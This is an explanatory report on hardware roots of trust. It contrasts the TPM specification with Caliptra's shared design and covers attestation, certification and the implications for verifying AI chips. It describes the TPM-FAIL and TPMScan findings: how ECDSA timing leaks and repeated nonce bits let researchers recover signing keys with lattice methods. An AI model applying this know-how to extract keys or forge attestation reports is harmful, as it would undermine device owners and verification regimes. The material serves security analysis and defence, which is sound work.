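# Shared Hardware Design or Shared Specification: Caliptra, the TPM and Consistent Security Across AI Chip Makers

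## Two ways to give rival chipmakers the same security hardware

A root of trust is the part of a chip that everything else relies on to check software and to prove the chip's identity. Smartphones, laptops and servers contain one. The *roots of trust* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". It has to be trusted because nothing beneath it can check it. An international definition, quoted in the *root of trust* entry of AKIT, an Estonian security glossary, requires the component to always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected".

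Rival chipmakers can get a common root of trust by following the same specification or by using the same design. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry body, publishes a specification for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores keys and signs reports about a computer's state. Each maker then builds its own version. With Caliptra, chipmakers instead share the circuit design and the code that runs on it. Mark Russinovich and Bryan Kelly of Microsoft announced it in 2022, together with AMD, Google and Nvidia, as a reusable open-source block for processors, graphics chips and accelerators.

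### From power-on to a signed report

When a server processor powers on, the first code it runs comes from ROM, memory whose contents are permanently fixed at the factory. This code loads the next piece of software, usually a small block of firmware, and checks its digital signature using a public key that the maker has stored in the ROM or in fuses, tiny elements on the chip that can store a value once. If the signature is valid, the firmware starts and checks the next stage in the same way, and so on towards the operating system. A failed check normally halts the machine. This process is called secure boot or verified boot.

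Secure boot establishes that the holder of the right key approved the software, but it gives a remote party no evidence to examine. An old release with a known hole may also still carry a valid signature, so secure boot can accept it unless the chip enforces a minimum version. In measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next stage (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the software changes) and stores it in the root of trust before handing over control. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains that secure boot stops on a failure, whereas measured boot records the hash and continues. Many machines use both.

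The record has to survive the software it describes, which may be hostile. A TPM therefore keeps measurements in 24 registers that no software can write to directly. Software can only "extend" a register, as Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, set out:

new value = h(old value ‖ measurement)

Here h is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. If the register starts at 0 and the machine measures a bootloader b and then a kernel k, the register ends at h(h(0 ‖ b) ‖ k). Suppose an attacker has replaced the bootloader with b′. The ROM puts h(0 ‖ b′) in the register before b′ runs. To hide the change, the attacker would need a further input that brings the register to the value the original software produces, and cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can find one. The malicious bootloader still gets control of the machine, but it cannot remove its measurement from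 the register. Lacko and Švenda cite physical attacks on separate TPM chips that defeat this guarantee, in which the attacker resets the TPM alone and then sends it the measurements of unmodified software.

Caliptra also ties the measurements to the chip's keys, through a scheme called DICE. The chip combines a secret unique to it with the hashes of its firmware and derives its signing keys from the result, so modified firmware gets different keys (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, *MJOLNIR*, 2026).

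Attestation is the last step. A remote verifier sends the chip a nonce, an unpredictable number used once. The root of trust signs the nonce and the recorded measurements with a private key that only the hardware holds. The verifier checks that a certificate links the signature to a manufacturer it accepts, and that the nonce is the one it sent, so that an old report can't be reused. In a TPM system, the verifier also receives a log of every measurement. It recomputes the register values from the log, compares them with the signed ones, and looks up each entry among the hashes of known software.

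The Internet's standards body has a common vocabulary for this exchange. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, separates the verifier, which appraises the evidence, from the "relying party", which acts on the result. Its example of a relying party is a bank that refuses to transact with a system not known to be in a good state. An "endorser", typically the manufacturer, vouches that the device's measuring and signing can be trusted.

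A sound root of trust signs whatever measurements it receives, so the signature can be valid even when the log is incomplete or the measurements are inconsistent. The log may be incomplete because a stage that nobody measured leaves no entry. Lacko and Švenda traced TPM use in Linux systems built on systemd, a widely used set of system services, across versions released from 2020 to 2025. They found that TPM use varied widely, and that measurements in some set-ups were so inconsistent that remote attestation was unreliable.

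The other weakness is at the bottom of the chain. The ROM can hash itself, but a malicious ROM could report any hash. The verifier therefore has to rely on the manufacturer's word for the lowest layer. In *TPM 101*, a set of course slides from 2012, Segall told students that one trusts the chip because the manufacturer says it meets the specification.

### Where the sharing stops

A security component starts as a specification of what it must do. Engineers then write the circuit as register-transfer level (RTL) source code, which design tools turn into a network of logic gates and then a layout, a file of geometric shapes. A factory makes the silicon from the layout, with the ROM's contents built in. The component also runs firmware, normally loaded from rewritable storage.

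| Layer | Can it change after manufacture? | TPM | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Yes, but a revision reaches existing chips only through firmware | Common | Common |
| RTL | No; corrections go into new chips | Each maker's own | Common |
| ROM | No | Each maker's own | Common |
| Firmware | Usually, through signed updates | Each maker's own, though makers may copy published code | Common |
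| Silicon | No, apart from fuses not yet set | Each maker's own | Each maker's own |

How much harm a mistake does depends on the second column. MacDonald and colleagues point out that flaws in ROM or RTL persist in every device that ships with them. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (2021) documents such a flaw in a family of Xilinx FPGAs, chips whose circuitry the buyer configures by loading a file. The researchers broke the encryption that protects the file, so the configuration was no longer secret or reliably authentic. No patch was available, so owners could only make attacks harder or move to a different chip.

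The two models differ in how much the makers share. In the specification model, they share only a document. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) includes a reference implementation in C, but makers may rewrite it in any language "as long as the observable behavior is equivalent". According to the same text, the reference code probably contains errors, some of which could lead to an exploit, and a compliant TPM need not reproduce them. The Trusted Computing Group still revises the document, and its *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists Version 185, from March 2026, as current, alongside a list of errata.

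In the shared-design model, chipmakers also share the RTL, ROM and firmware. According to the *Caliptra* specification from CHIPS Alliance, the open-source hardware group that hosts the project, chipmakers should adopt the reference code "as-is, without modification". The specification does not cover the physical work of integrating it into silicon. A chipmaker that builds Caliptra into its own chip still has to connect the block to the rest of the processor, have the chip made and load the secrets that give each device its identity.

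The two approaches overlap more than the table suggests. TPM makers that copy the reference code share an implementation, even though the specification allows them to write their own. Caliptra integrators write their own code for the surrounding chip, and that code sends measurements to the root of trust.

### Shared designs and open designs

Russinovich and Kelly cited growing needs for consistency and transparency as their reasons for Caliptra. Caliptra is supposed to deliver both, but they are separate properties, because a design can be shared, meaning that several makers build it, without being open to inspection by outsiders.

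Rival chipmakers can also share a security component without an open-source project if one company supplies it to all of them. Microsoft designs the Pluton security processor, writes its software and delivers updates through Windows Update, while AMD, Intel and Qualcomm build it into their processors. It is unclear, however, how much of the hardware is the same across the three. heise online's *Microsoft security controller Pluton is also coming to Intel Core* reports that Intel added Pluton by expanding the security engine it had been putting in its own processors for years.

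A design can also be open without being shared among chipmakers. *SYNFI* (2022) describes earlier root-of-trust chips as closed, proprietary designs whose manufacturers buyers had to trust, and calls OpenTitan the first open-source alternative. Outsiders could read OpenTitan's source code even if only one company made the chip. *SYNFI* also notes that attackers can read the code, so the countermeasures have to work against someone who knows exactly where they are.

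Publishing a chip's design does not prove that the manufactured chip matches it. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, a 2024 survey of problems in secure hardware, raises the question of how to verify that a given chip corresponds to a given design. Most companies that design chips send their layouts to an outside factory, and *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) notes that an interceptor, a rogue engineer or the factory itself could alter a layout along the way. Detailed inspection under an electron microscope is expensive and typically destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Even this inspection may miss an alteration. In microscope images of chips from four manufacturing generations, Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of logic cells that do different jobs but look the same, and they used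 such pairs to build a back door into the design of a small processor core.

Less invasive methods reveal less detail. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, used infrared light and a modified digital camera to photograph chips through their backs without removing them from the circuit board. The pictures show memory blocks and other large structures, but not individual gates. The method works best on open designs, because an inspector doesn't know what to look for in a closed one. Publishing a design therefore makes physical inspection more useful but does not replace it.

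### What consistent assurance would mean

For AI chips, this question matters in practice once a rule relies on what the chips report. Suppose a treaty requires data-centre operators to prove which firmware their accelerators run, and the accelerators come from several makers. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier can translate each maker's evidence into a vendor-neutral result, so the relying party needs to trust only one entity. They also warn that devices differ in how well they resist attack, which makes the results "qualitatively different in strength". A plain "compliant" would hide that difference. An operator trying to evade the rule could buy from the maker whose signing keys were easiest to steal, so the rule would be only as dependable as the least secure chip it accepted.

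The treaty body needs assurance. NIST's *Security Assurance* glossary entry defines this, among other ways, as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds. Another definition there divides it into functions that work correctly, protection against accidental errors and resistance to deliberate attack. Because assurance requires grounds for confidence, if two chips are equally secure but experts have examined only one, only that one offers much assurance. Asking whether assurance is consistent across makers therefore involves three questions.

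A common specification is meant to make all vendors' chips behave alike, and conformance tests can measure how closely they do. The TPM specification deliberately allows some variation. It does not fix the order in which a chip performs its checks, so a command with two mistakes may return different error codes on different TPMs. Many commands are also optional unless the specification for a particular kind of machine requires them. These differences are more a nuisance for software writers than a danger.

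Two chips that behave the same way may not be equally hard to break. Both can return valid signatures while one leaks its signing key through the time it takes or the power it draws. The Trusted Computing Group reasons that platforms built from components with identical behaviour should have the same trust properties. That is right if "behaviour" includes everything an attacker can observe, but the group's compliance rule covers only what a TPM does at its command interface. Common RTL makes the chips more alike, but it cannot make them equally resistant to physical attack, because leakage also depends on the layout, the manufacturing process and the power supply around the block. Chips can also be equally weak, since a common-mode flaw, one that many products inherit from the same design or code, makes them all equally easy to break.

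How easily an outsider can check either claim depends on whether the makers share a design and whether that design is open. With five separate, closed designs, an inspector has to negotiate access and repeat the analysis for each one, and the makers may not all grant the same access. A shared but closed design removes the repetition, but one owner still controls access. If the design is both shared and open, anyone can review the source once and apply the findings to every maker that used it unchanged. The inspector would still have to confirm for each maker that the chip contains that design and that the surrounding circuitry sends it accurate measurements.

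## The TPM as one specification with many implementations

The Trusted Computing Group is a not-for-profit organisation that began in 2003 with 14 companies and now has more than 75, including component makers, software developers and infrastructure providers. It took over an existing specification for a security chip and published it as an open standard. Members draft the specifications in working groups, and anyone can download the documents for free and build products from them. The current family of specifications, TPM 2.0, came out in 2014 and became an international standard, ISO/IEC 11889, the following year. Most business laptops and servers now sold contain a TPM.

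A common specification suits an industry with competing suppliers. A PC maker may buy security chips from several of them, and Windows and Linux have to work with every chip. If all the chips accept the same commands, each operating system needs only one driver, and a remote verifier can read every chip's reports with the same program. Each supplier can still use its own circuit design and keep it secret from rivals.

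### What TPM 2.0 fixes and what it leaves open

A TPM is a passive component that acts only when software on the computer sends it a command, so it can withhold a key but can't stop a machine from starting. The TPM 2.0 specification defines each command, down to the order and size of its fields, and the data structures that commands carry. It also defines how a TPM organises its keys and how its measurement registers behave.

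The keys belong to hierarchies. The endorsement hierarchy serves to show that the TPM is genuine, the storage hierarchy protects the owner's keys and data, and the computer's own firmware controls the platform hierarchy. Each hierarchy starts from a primary seed, a large random number held inside the TPM, from which the TPM computes its primary keys:

primary key = KDF(seed, key parameters)

A key derivation function (KDF) turns one secret into others. The same seed and parameters give the same key each time, so the TPM can recompute a primary key instead of storing it. The TPM generates ordinary keys with its random number generator. It can then export them, encrypted, to the computer's disk and load them again when needed, so a chip with very little memory can manage many keys.

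The measurement registers, called platform configuration registers (PCRs), all follow the extend rule described earlier. For TPM 2.0, the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019) leaves the number of PCRs to a companion specification for each type of machine, or to the maker. The usual 24 come from the companion specification for PCs. TPM 2.0 is a library of functions, and the companion specifications select from it.

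None of these documents specifies the circuit or the processor, and none contains code for the low-level cryptography, such as the arithmetic behind RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, so each maker has to supply its own. The TPM 2.0 text defines a "shielded location" as one whose data only the TPM can reach, but doesn't explain how to build one that withstands a laboratory attack. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0 Library Part 3* (2025) does not require a TPM to meet "any particular level of conformance", so in practice certification schemes determine how strong the protection must be.

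The 2025 text also describes requiring a single firmware update method as impractical, and it allows any method that fits the general description. Makers use firmware updates to repair flaws in TPMs already in use, so the repair mechanism differs from maker to maker.

### A signed quote, step by step

A "quote" is the TPM's signed report of its registers. Suppose a verifier wants evidence about a PC's firmware and bootloader, which the machine has measured into PCR 0 and PCR 4. The verifier sends a nonce. Software on the PC then issues the command TPM2_Quote with the nonce, the list of registers, a signature scheme and a reference to the signing key. The TPM proceeds as follows:

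1. It checks that the command has a valid header and the right length, and that it implements the command. It also checks that it has started up properly and is not in the middle of a firmware update.
2. It checks that the signing key is loaded and that the caller has authority to use it.
3. It joins the values of the selected registers and hashes them: d = h(PCR 0 ‖ PCR 4).
4. It fills in a standard structure with d, the list of registers, the nonce, its firmware version, its clock and the number of times it has been reset. The structure opens with a fixed four-byte value, FF 54 43 47 in hexadecimal, whose last three bytes spell "TCG".
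5. It hashes the structure, signs the hash with the private key, and returns the structure and the signature.

The fixed opening guards against forged reports. Without it, an attacker who controls the PC could write a false report and have the TPM sign it as ordinary data. TPM 2.0 has "restricted" signing keys, which will not sign outside data that begins with those four bytes. If a structure begins with them and has a valid signature from a restricted key, a verifier can conclude that the TPM wrote it.

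Every compliant TPM that offers this command must return this structure, with d computed in this way. The firmware version numbers in it, however, follow each maker's own scheme, so the verifier needs a list for each maker to tell a patched version from a vulnerable one. If the signing key lies outside the endorsement and platform hierarchies, the TPM also hides the firmware version and the reset counts by adding a secret offset that differs for each key. This stops anyone from using those numbers to link reports signed by different keys to one machine. A verifier that needs the TPM's firmware version from the quote should therefore require a signing key from the endorsement hierarchy.

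Makers have the most freedom in how they carry out the steps. A separate TPM chip receives the command over a few wires on the circuit board, whereas a TPM inside the main processor may read it directly from memory. One maker may compute the signature with a dedicated circuit and another with software. Under ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve signature scheme, two correct TPMs with the same key and data would usually return different signatures because each signature uses a fresh random number. The verifier checks only that the signature is valid. The random number must stay secret because anyone who learns it can calculate the private key, but a valid quote does not show whether the number has leaked.

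### Reference code as part of the standard

The 2019 edition of TPM 2.0 has four parts. Part 1 explains the architecture, mostly as background. Part 2 defines the constants and data structures. Part 3 defines the commands through tables, written descriptions and C code, and Part 4 contains the supporting C code. If the parts conflict, Part 2 overrides the others. Within Part 3, the tables override the C code, and both override the written descriptions.

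If the code and the prose in the TPM specification disagree about a command, the code takes precedence. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module Library — Part 3* (2015) likewise makes the behaviour of the C code "normative" (binding). The 2025 edition refers to the code separately from Part 3, as the Reference Code, but both are still needed to describe fully what a TPM must do. A maker that writes all its own code still has to study the reference code, because its product has to give equivalent results.

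Code in the annexes to Part 4 has a lower status. It is included to complete a working program, and it connects to a simulation instead of real hardware. The Trusted Computing Group expects every maker to change it extensively to fit its chip and to satisfy evaluators.

Since the code is part of the standard, the Trusted Computing Group corrects bugs in it through errata. Its *Errata for TCG Trusted Platform Module Library* (2026) mark each correction as affecting the text, the code or both. An entry from 2020 concerns padding in an RSA decryption routine and affects only the code. These errata, last updated in August 2026, apply to the 2019 edition, which has had three successors. TPMs built to different editions are in use at the same time and may support different algorithms. Version 185, from March 2026, added signature and key-exchange methods designed to resist quantum computers, according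 to the group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026). By June, SEALSQ's *QVault TPM 185 Technical Datasheet* (2026) described a chip built to that version.

"TPM 2.0" is therefore a loose description for buyers. The Trusted Computing Group has since set minimum requirements for calling a TPM ready for post-quantum cryptography, and it distinguishes products that meet them from those that are merely upgradeable. Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* reports that the requirements should help buyers avoid products that advertise compliance without all the required capabilities.

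Makers have good reason to start from the reference code. The licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it for free, including in commercial products. The Trusted Computing Group's *Official TPM 2.0 Reference Implementation* contains the complete source code and a simulator, so a developer can run a working software TPM without designing any hardware.

Each maker decides how much of the reference code to keep. Virtual TPMs often keep most of it. For example, the open-source library libtpms, which supplies TPMs to virtual machines on the QEMU emulator, is based on the reference code. A chipmaker might keep the code that reads commands and checks permissions, but replace the cryptography, storage and random number generation with routines for its own hardware. Another might write everything from scratch. Makers of discrete and firmware TPMs rarely publish their firmware, so outsiders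 may learn that it contains reference code only when a bug in that code turns up in the product.

This makes the TPM a hybrid of the two models. TPMs from different makers normally have separate circuits and often separate cryptography, but they may share the code that handles commands. A flaw in that published code can therefore appear in several makers' TPMs, while an error in one maker's signing routine may well affect only its own.

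### Discrete, firmware and virtual TPMs

The specification allows very different products to call themselves TPMs.

| Type | Where it runs | Main makers | What its secrets depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | A chip of its own | Infineon, STMicroelectronics, Nuvoton | The chip's resistance to tampering and leakage |
| Firmware | A secure processor or protected mode inside the main chip | Intel, AMD, Qualcomm | The main chip's hardware and its other privileged firmware |
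| Virtual | Software on the host of a virtual machine | Microsoft, VMware, Google, Amazon | The host's software and whoever operates it |

A discrete TPM is a separate chip that does little besides TPM functions, so it can run a small amount of code on hardware designed to resist tampering. Its weak point is the connection to the rest of the computer. Someone with access to the circuit board can intercept signals on the wires, or reset the chip separately from the processor, as in the attacks that Lacko and Švenda cite.

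A firmware TPM removes those exposed wires and saves the cost of a chip. But it shares silicon with other functions, and a flaw in the secure processor can expose everything the TPM holds. Companies other than the chipmaker can also supply the software. In September 2025, the Trusted Computing Group publicised a TPM from the security company SecEdge for chips with Arm TrustZone, a protected mode of Arm processors.

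One server may host many virtual machines, each of which needs its own registers and keys, so the host software creates a virtual TPM for each machine. This works well if the customer trusts the cloud operator. It is much less useful to a treaty body that wants evidence about the operator, because whoever controls the host may be able to read the virtual TPM's keys or change its registers. To prevent this, the host would need separate protection rooted in hardware.

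All three types return quotes in the same format. To tell them apart, a verifier has to check the endorsement certificate, in which the manufacturer identifies itself and the model. A rule that accepted any valid TPM 2.0 quote would treat a program on the operator's own server the same as a tamper-resistant chip.

### Conformity tests and security certificates

Members of the Trusted Computing Group test their own products for conformity by running the group's automated test suites, then submit the results. The group confirms that the results show a pass, but does not check how the manufacturer ran the tests. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Certified Products* page states that the group "does not test products for conformance". The test suites cover only functions, such as whether a command returns the right output for given inputs.

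To gain the Trusted Computing Group's certification, a PC TPM also needs a security certificate under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. A licensed laboratory checks the TPM against a protection profile, a list of threats and requirements for one class of product, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work. The Trusted Computing Group writes the protection profile for TPMs.

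The required level is "EAL4+ Moderate". EAL stands for evaluation assurance level, on a scale from 1 to 7 that describes how thoroughly the laboratory examines a product, including its design documents and tests. At EAL4, evaluators also see source code or the hardware equivalent. The plus sign means that the profile adds requirements from outside the standard EAL4 package. In the Trusted Computing Group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2025), these concern:

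- procedures for receiving reports of flaws and correcting them;
- security at the sites where the maker develops the TPM;
- a more demanding vulnerability analysis, in which the TPM has to withstand attackers with "moderate" attack potential.

Evaluators estimate attack potential from the time, expertise, equipment, access and knowledge of the design that an attack would require. An EAL4 certificate without the addition covers only attackers one step weaker, those with "enhanced-basic" attack potential.

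The profile supplies much of what the TPM 2.0 specification omits. It covers the hardware, firmware and user guidance together, and its 16 threats include physical tampering, faulty cryptography and the leakage of secrets during use. It describes the typical TPM as a single chip attached to a PC, which fits a discrete TPM best. For a firmware TPM, the evaluated hardware would have to include the relevant parts of the main processor. The evaluation covers the TPM only until it is delivered to the computer maker, so it does not cover how that company mounts the chip or what its boot software measures. A certified TPM can also have flaws within the scope of the evaluation. In 2019, researchers extracted a signing key from a certified TPM by timing its operations.

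A certificate applies to particular hardware with particular firmware. *Trusted Platform Module ST33TPHF2XSPI ST33TPHF2XI2C Security Target* (Collart, 2026), the basis for evaluating two STMicroelectronics TPMs, specifies the exact firmware for each, 1.771 and 2.771. The document's first version, from 2022, covered firmware 1.769. The protection profile warns that a TPM may no longer be certified after an update, depending on the maker's policy. A rule that requires certified firmware may therefore force operators to keep a version with a known vulnerability until the new certificate arrives, while a rule that accepts any update from the maker would allow code that no laboratory has examined.

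FIPS 140 is a separate US standard for cryptographic modules, which may be chips, firmware or software libraries. US federal agencies use it when they buy products that protect sensitive data with cryptography. The Trusted Computing Group's certification does not require it. Accredited laboratories test modules at one of four security levels, checking areas such as approved algorithms, key handling and self-tests, but they do not check whether a TPM follows the TPM 2.0 command set. A TPM can lose its current certificate without any change to the chip when a new version of the standard replaces the old one. In Electronic Specifier's *STMicroelectronics launches first FIPS 140-3 certified TPMs for systems*, a marketing director at the company said that all certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, were due to expire in September 2026.

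In 2026, the Trusted Computing Group counted 85 certified TPM products. This figure doesn't show how many independent designs exist, because one maker can certify several chips and firmware versions. The group can also list a product as "In Progress" once the conformity tests are complete and the Common Criteria body has given preliminary approval. Its other certification programmes cover network products (10 certified) and storage devices (one certified). It has no programme for DICE, the scheme Caliptra uses to tie a chip's keys to its firmware.

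## TPM-FAIL and the differences between vendors' TPMs

In *TPM-FAIL* (2019), Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues measured how long TPMs from STMicroelectronics (ST), Intel, Infineon and Nuvoton took to sign messages. All four makers followed the TPM 2.0 specification, but the researchers recovered private signing keys only from Intel's TPM and ST's, a certified discrete chip.

The TPMs shared a specification and still differed in security, but the leaks were in code that the specification leaves to each maker. A later survey also found that one of the two TPMs that had seemed sound leaked when it used other signature schemes.

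### Why signing time can reveal a key

To sign a message with ECDSA, a TPM hashes the message to a number z and picks a random number k, which it uses only once. It then computes two values:

r = x-coordinate of kG, mod n

s = k⁻¹(z + rd) mod n

Here d is the private key, G is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve, and kG is the sum of k copies of G under the curve's addition rule. "Mod n" means results wrap round to 0 at n, a public number close to 2²⁵⁶ for the curve in the main tests, and k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 mod n when multiplied by k. The signature is the pair (r, s). Cryptographers call k a nonce, but it is not the nonce that a verifier sends.

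Rearranging the second equation gives d = r⁻¹(sk − z) mod n, so k must stay secret because anyone who learns it for one signature can compute d. Someone who sees only signatures can't use this formula, because each signature adds one equation but also a new unknown k, so t signatures give t equations in t + 1 unknowns.

Signing time could reveal whether k began with zeros. The slow step is calculating kG, and a simple program works through the binary digits of k from the left, starting at the first 1, so it finishes sooner if k begins with zeros. The timings suggest that ST's chip worked this way, one digit at a time. Intel's TPM apparently took four digits at a time and skipped any groups of zeros at the front.

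An unusually fast signature therefore reveals that its k begins with zeros. One random k in 16 begins with at least four zeros, and one in 256 with at least eight. Four zeros reveal only four of k's 256 binary digits, but every signature depends on the same d, so an attacker can combine information from many signatures. Suppose an attacker has 78 signatures whose k begins with at least four zeros, and tests a wrong value of d. For each signature, the equation k = s⁻¹(z + rd) mod n then gives an essentially random k, which has a 1 in 16 chance of beginning with four zeros. The chance that all 78 do so is 1 in 16⁷⁸, or 1 in 2³¹². There are only about 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, so the true key is almost certainly the only one that fits all 78 signatures.

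The same reasoning roughly predicts how many fast signatures an attacker needs. If each one reveals four bits of information about a 256-bit key, the minimum is 64. Moghimi and colleagues succeeded in 92% of attempts with 78 signatures. With eight known zero bits per signature, they needed 35 signatures, where the minimum is 32. With twelve, they needed 23, where the minimum is 22.

There are too many possible keys (about 2²⁵⁶) to test one by one, but an attacker can find the right one using a lattice, a regular grid of points, in this case with dozens of dimensions. The signatures define a lattice in which one point has the unknown values of k among its coordinates. Because those values are all unusually small, the point is much closer to the origin than one would expect in such a grid. Efficient methods for finding points near the origin, known as short vectors, have existed since the 1980s,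 and at these sizes the search takes between a few seconds and about a minute. The point's coordinates also reveal the private key, d.

The standard defence is constant-time code, which does the same amount of work whatever the value of k.

### Which TPMs leaked

The researchers tested eight computers. Five used Intel's firmware TPM, and the other three had discrete chips from ST, Infineon and Nuvoton. They had no access to the makers' source code, so they treated each TPM as a black box, sending it commands and recording how long each command took.

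The researchers used the computer's main processor to time the TPMs, which are slow by comparison. Intel's TPM took about 130 milliseconds to produce an ECDSA signature, or about 470 million clock cycles of the main processor on one test machine. The standard Linux driver would have hidden small timing differences, because it waits 20 milliseconds before checking whether the TPM has finished and doubles the wait after each check. The researchers changed it to check continuously.

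The researchers first loaded their own keys into the TPMs. Because they knew the private key d, they could calculate the nonce k used in each signature and compare it with the signing time. They later confirmed the attacks on the Intel and ST products with keys that the TPMs had generated internally.

| TPM | ECDSA signing time | RSA signing time |
|---|---|---|
| Intel (firmware) | Fell in steps, one for every four leading zeros of k | Varied with the key |
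| ST (discrete) | Fell steadily with each leading zero of k | Fairly uniform |
| Infineon (discrete) | Varied, but with no pattern that the researchers could exploit | Fairly uniform |
| Nuvoton (discrete) | Constant | Varied with the key |

The chips ranked differently on RSA, the older signature method. Nuvoton's chip was the only one with constant-time ECDSA, but its RSA signing time depended on the key. This variation seemed to reveal only a few bits of each RSA key, too few to recover the rest.

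For the two TPMs that leaked through ECDSA, the effort depended on how precisely an attacker could measure time:

| Attacker | TPM | Scheme | Signatures needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator of the computer | Intel | ECDSA | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Administrator of the computer | Intel | ECSchnorr | 1,040 | 3 minutes |
| Administrator of the computer | ST | ECDSA | 39,980 | 80 minutes |
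| Ordinary user of the computer | Intel | ECDSA | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| VPN client on the same network | Intel | ECDSA | 44,032 | About 5 hours |

The paper's abstract gives a shorter time for the first attack, with about 1,300 observations and less than two minutes.

The last row shows the remote attack on a server running strongSwan, an open-source program for virtual private networks (VPNs). The server used its TPM to prove its identity to each client that connected. A malicious client connected repeatedly, timing the server's replies and breaking off each time. It could have used the recovered key to pose as the server. The two machines shared a fast local network, and the attack would be harder over a noisier connection.

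ECSchnorr, another elliptic-curve scheme in the TPM 2.0 specification, also relies on a secret k. Moghimi and colleagues timed it using TPM2_Quote, the command that produces attestation reports. The rows for an administrator matter most for a rule that depends on such reports, because a data-centre operator administers its own machines and can request as many quotes as it likes. An operator that obtained the signing key could sign false register values in ordinary software, free of the TPM's restrictions.

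### How Intel and ST repaired their TPMs

The researchers informed Intel on 1 February 2019. Within two weeks, Intel had traced the leak to an outdated version of its own cryptography library. It released a firmware update on 12 November. *CVE-2019-11090* (2019), the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), covers Intel's firmware TPM and two other Intel subsystems, TXE and SPS, so the flaw affected several Intel products.

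ST learned of its leak on 15 May 2019. It supplied an updated TPM, and by 12 September the researchers had confirmed that it resisted the attack. Computer manufacturers had to pass the updates on to owners. ST's notice lists 14 affected firmware versions across four products, and nine fixed versions. Anyone checking versions remotely can't simply reject everything below a certain number, because 71.16 is fixed but 74.16 is vulnerable.

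ST also considers an update unnecessary if the system does not depend on ECDSA or already has other countermeasures. This is reasonable advice for a PC owner, but a treaty body would find it harder to apply, because a quote does not show what else the computer does with its TPM.

### Whether the specification was at fault

Both leaks came from the elliptic-curve arithmetic, which each maker supplies itself, and not from the TPM 2.0 specification. Researchers had already found similar weaknesses in earlier versions of Intel's library.

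The specification did not prevent the leaks either, and a leaky TPM can pass the Trusted Computing Group's conformity tests. Security certification was supposed to catch such flaws, but ST's chip had a Common Criteria EAL4+ certificate under a protection profile that explicitly covers timing attacks, as well as a FIPS 140-2 level 2 certificate. Moghimi and colleagues call this the second failure of the Common Criteria process for TPMs, after ROCA, a flaw in Infineon's RSA keys that researchers disclosed in 2017. They recommend continually adding new attacks to the evaluation process.

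One later case is more favourable to certification. Nuvoton's security advisory *SA-002* lists a Common Criteria laboratory, Serma Safety & Technology, among the discoverers of a timing leak in a newer line of the company's TPMs. Such laboratories can find timing leaks, but they do not do so reliably.

Separate implementation limited the damage from these flaws. All four makers would have leaked if they had used ST's signing routine, and none would have if they had used Nuvoton's ECDSA routine. Sharing code therefore makes it more important to choose and check that code well. It does not rule out this type of mistake, since researchers have found a timing leak in Caliptra too. Working separately did not make the errors independent either, as Intel and ST apparently took the same shortcut of skipping the zeros at the start of k.

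### TPMScan's survey of 78 firmware versions

Moghimi and colleagues tested only one firmware version from each of the three makers of discrete TPMs. In *TPMScan*, Svenda, Dufka and colleagues (2024) gathered data on 78 versions from six makers (Intel, AMD, Microsoft, Infineon, ST and Nuvoton) over seven years, using university computers, a testing cluster and volunteers' machines. For 45 of the versions, they collected at least 1,000 elliptic-curve keys and signatures for each supported combination of curve and scheme. They made the keys exportable so they could work out the k behind every signature and test whether it was random.

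Researchers later found timing leaks in TPMs from Intel, ST and Nuvoton, the three makers whose TPMs had shown key-dependent timing in 2019. The Intel and ST leaks affected key generation and every elliptic-curve scheme the researchers tested.

Svenda and colleagues' sample included Nuvoton firmware 1.3.2.8, the version that Moghimi and colleagues had tested for *TPM-FAIL*. Its ECDSA was still constant-time, but key generation, ECSchnorr and the anonymous attestation scheme ECDAA all leaked the leading digits of their secret numbers. Svenda and colleagues infer that Nuvoton had two routines for the same multiplication and used the safe one only for ECDSA. Nuvoton's separate implementation had therefore protected one scheme rather than the TPM in general.

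The good ECDSA result did not carry over to Nuvoton's 7.2 firmware. The company's advisory lists versions 7.2.0.1, 7.2.0.2 and 7.2.1.0 as leaking through ECDSA, ECSchnorr and ECDAA, and 7.2.2.0 as fixed. It does not mention the 1.3 versions. Svenda and colleagues complain generally that makers often failed to list every affected version or to fix every instance of the same flaw. Buyers must then do much of the work of finding out which TPMs are vulnerable, though they cannot read the firmware.

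### Predictable numbers in Intel's signatures

The most serious new flaw in the survey could be exploited without measuring timing. In three versions of Intel's firmware TPM, the last 32 bits of k were the same in every ECDSA and ECSchnorr signature. Each signature therefore leaked 32 bits, so nine leaked 288, more than the 256 in the key. Svenda and colleagues recovered a private key from nine signatures.

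The timing attack on Intel's TPM required an attacker to time the TPM as it produced about 1,250 signatures. Here an attacker needs only the signatures, which may be years old. Updating the firmware does not help if the owner keeps using the old key. The risk is greater for attestation, because a verifier that archives signed reports could be storing enough signatures for an attacker to forge new reports.

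All three versions also had the timing leak, and later Intel firmware has neither flaw. Intel publicly disclosed the timing leak but not the other flaw. According to Svenda and colleagues, Intel either removed that flaw by accident during wider changes or fixed it silently. Either way, owners had no warning that they should replace their keys.

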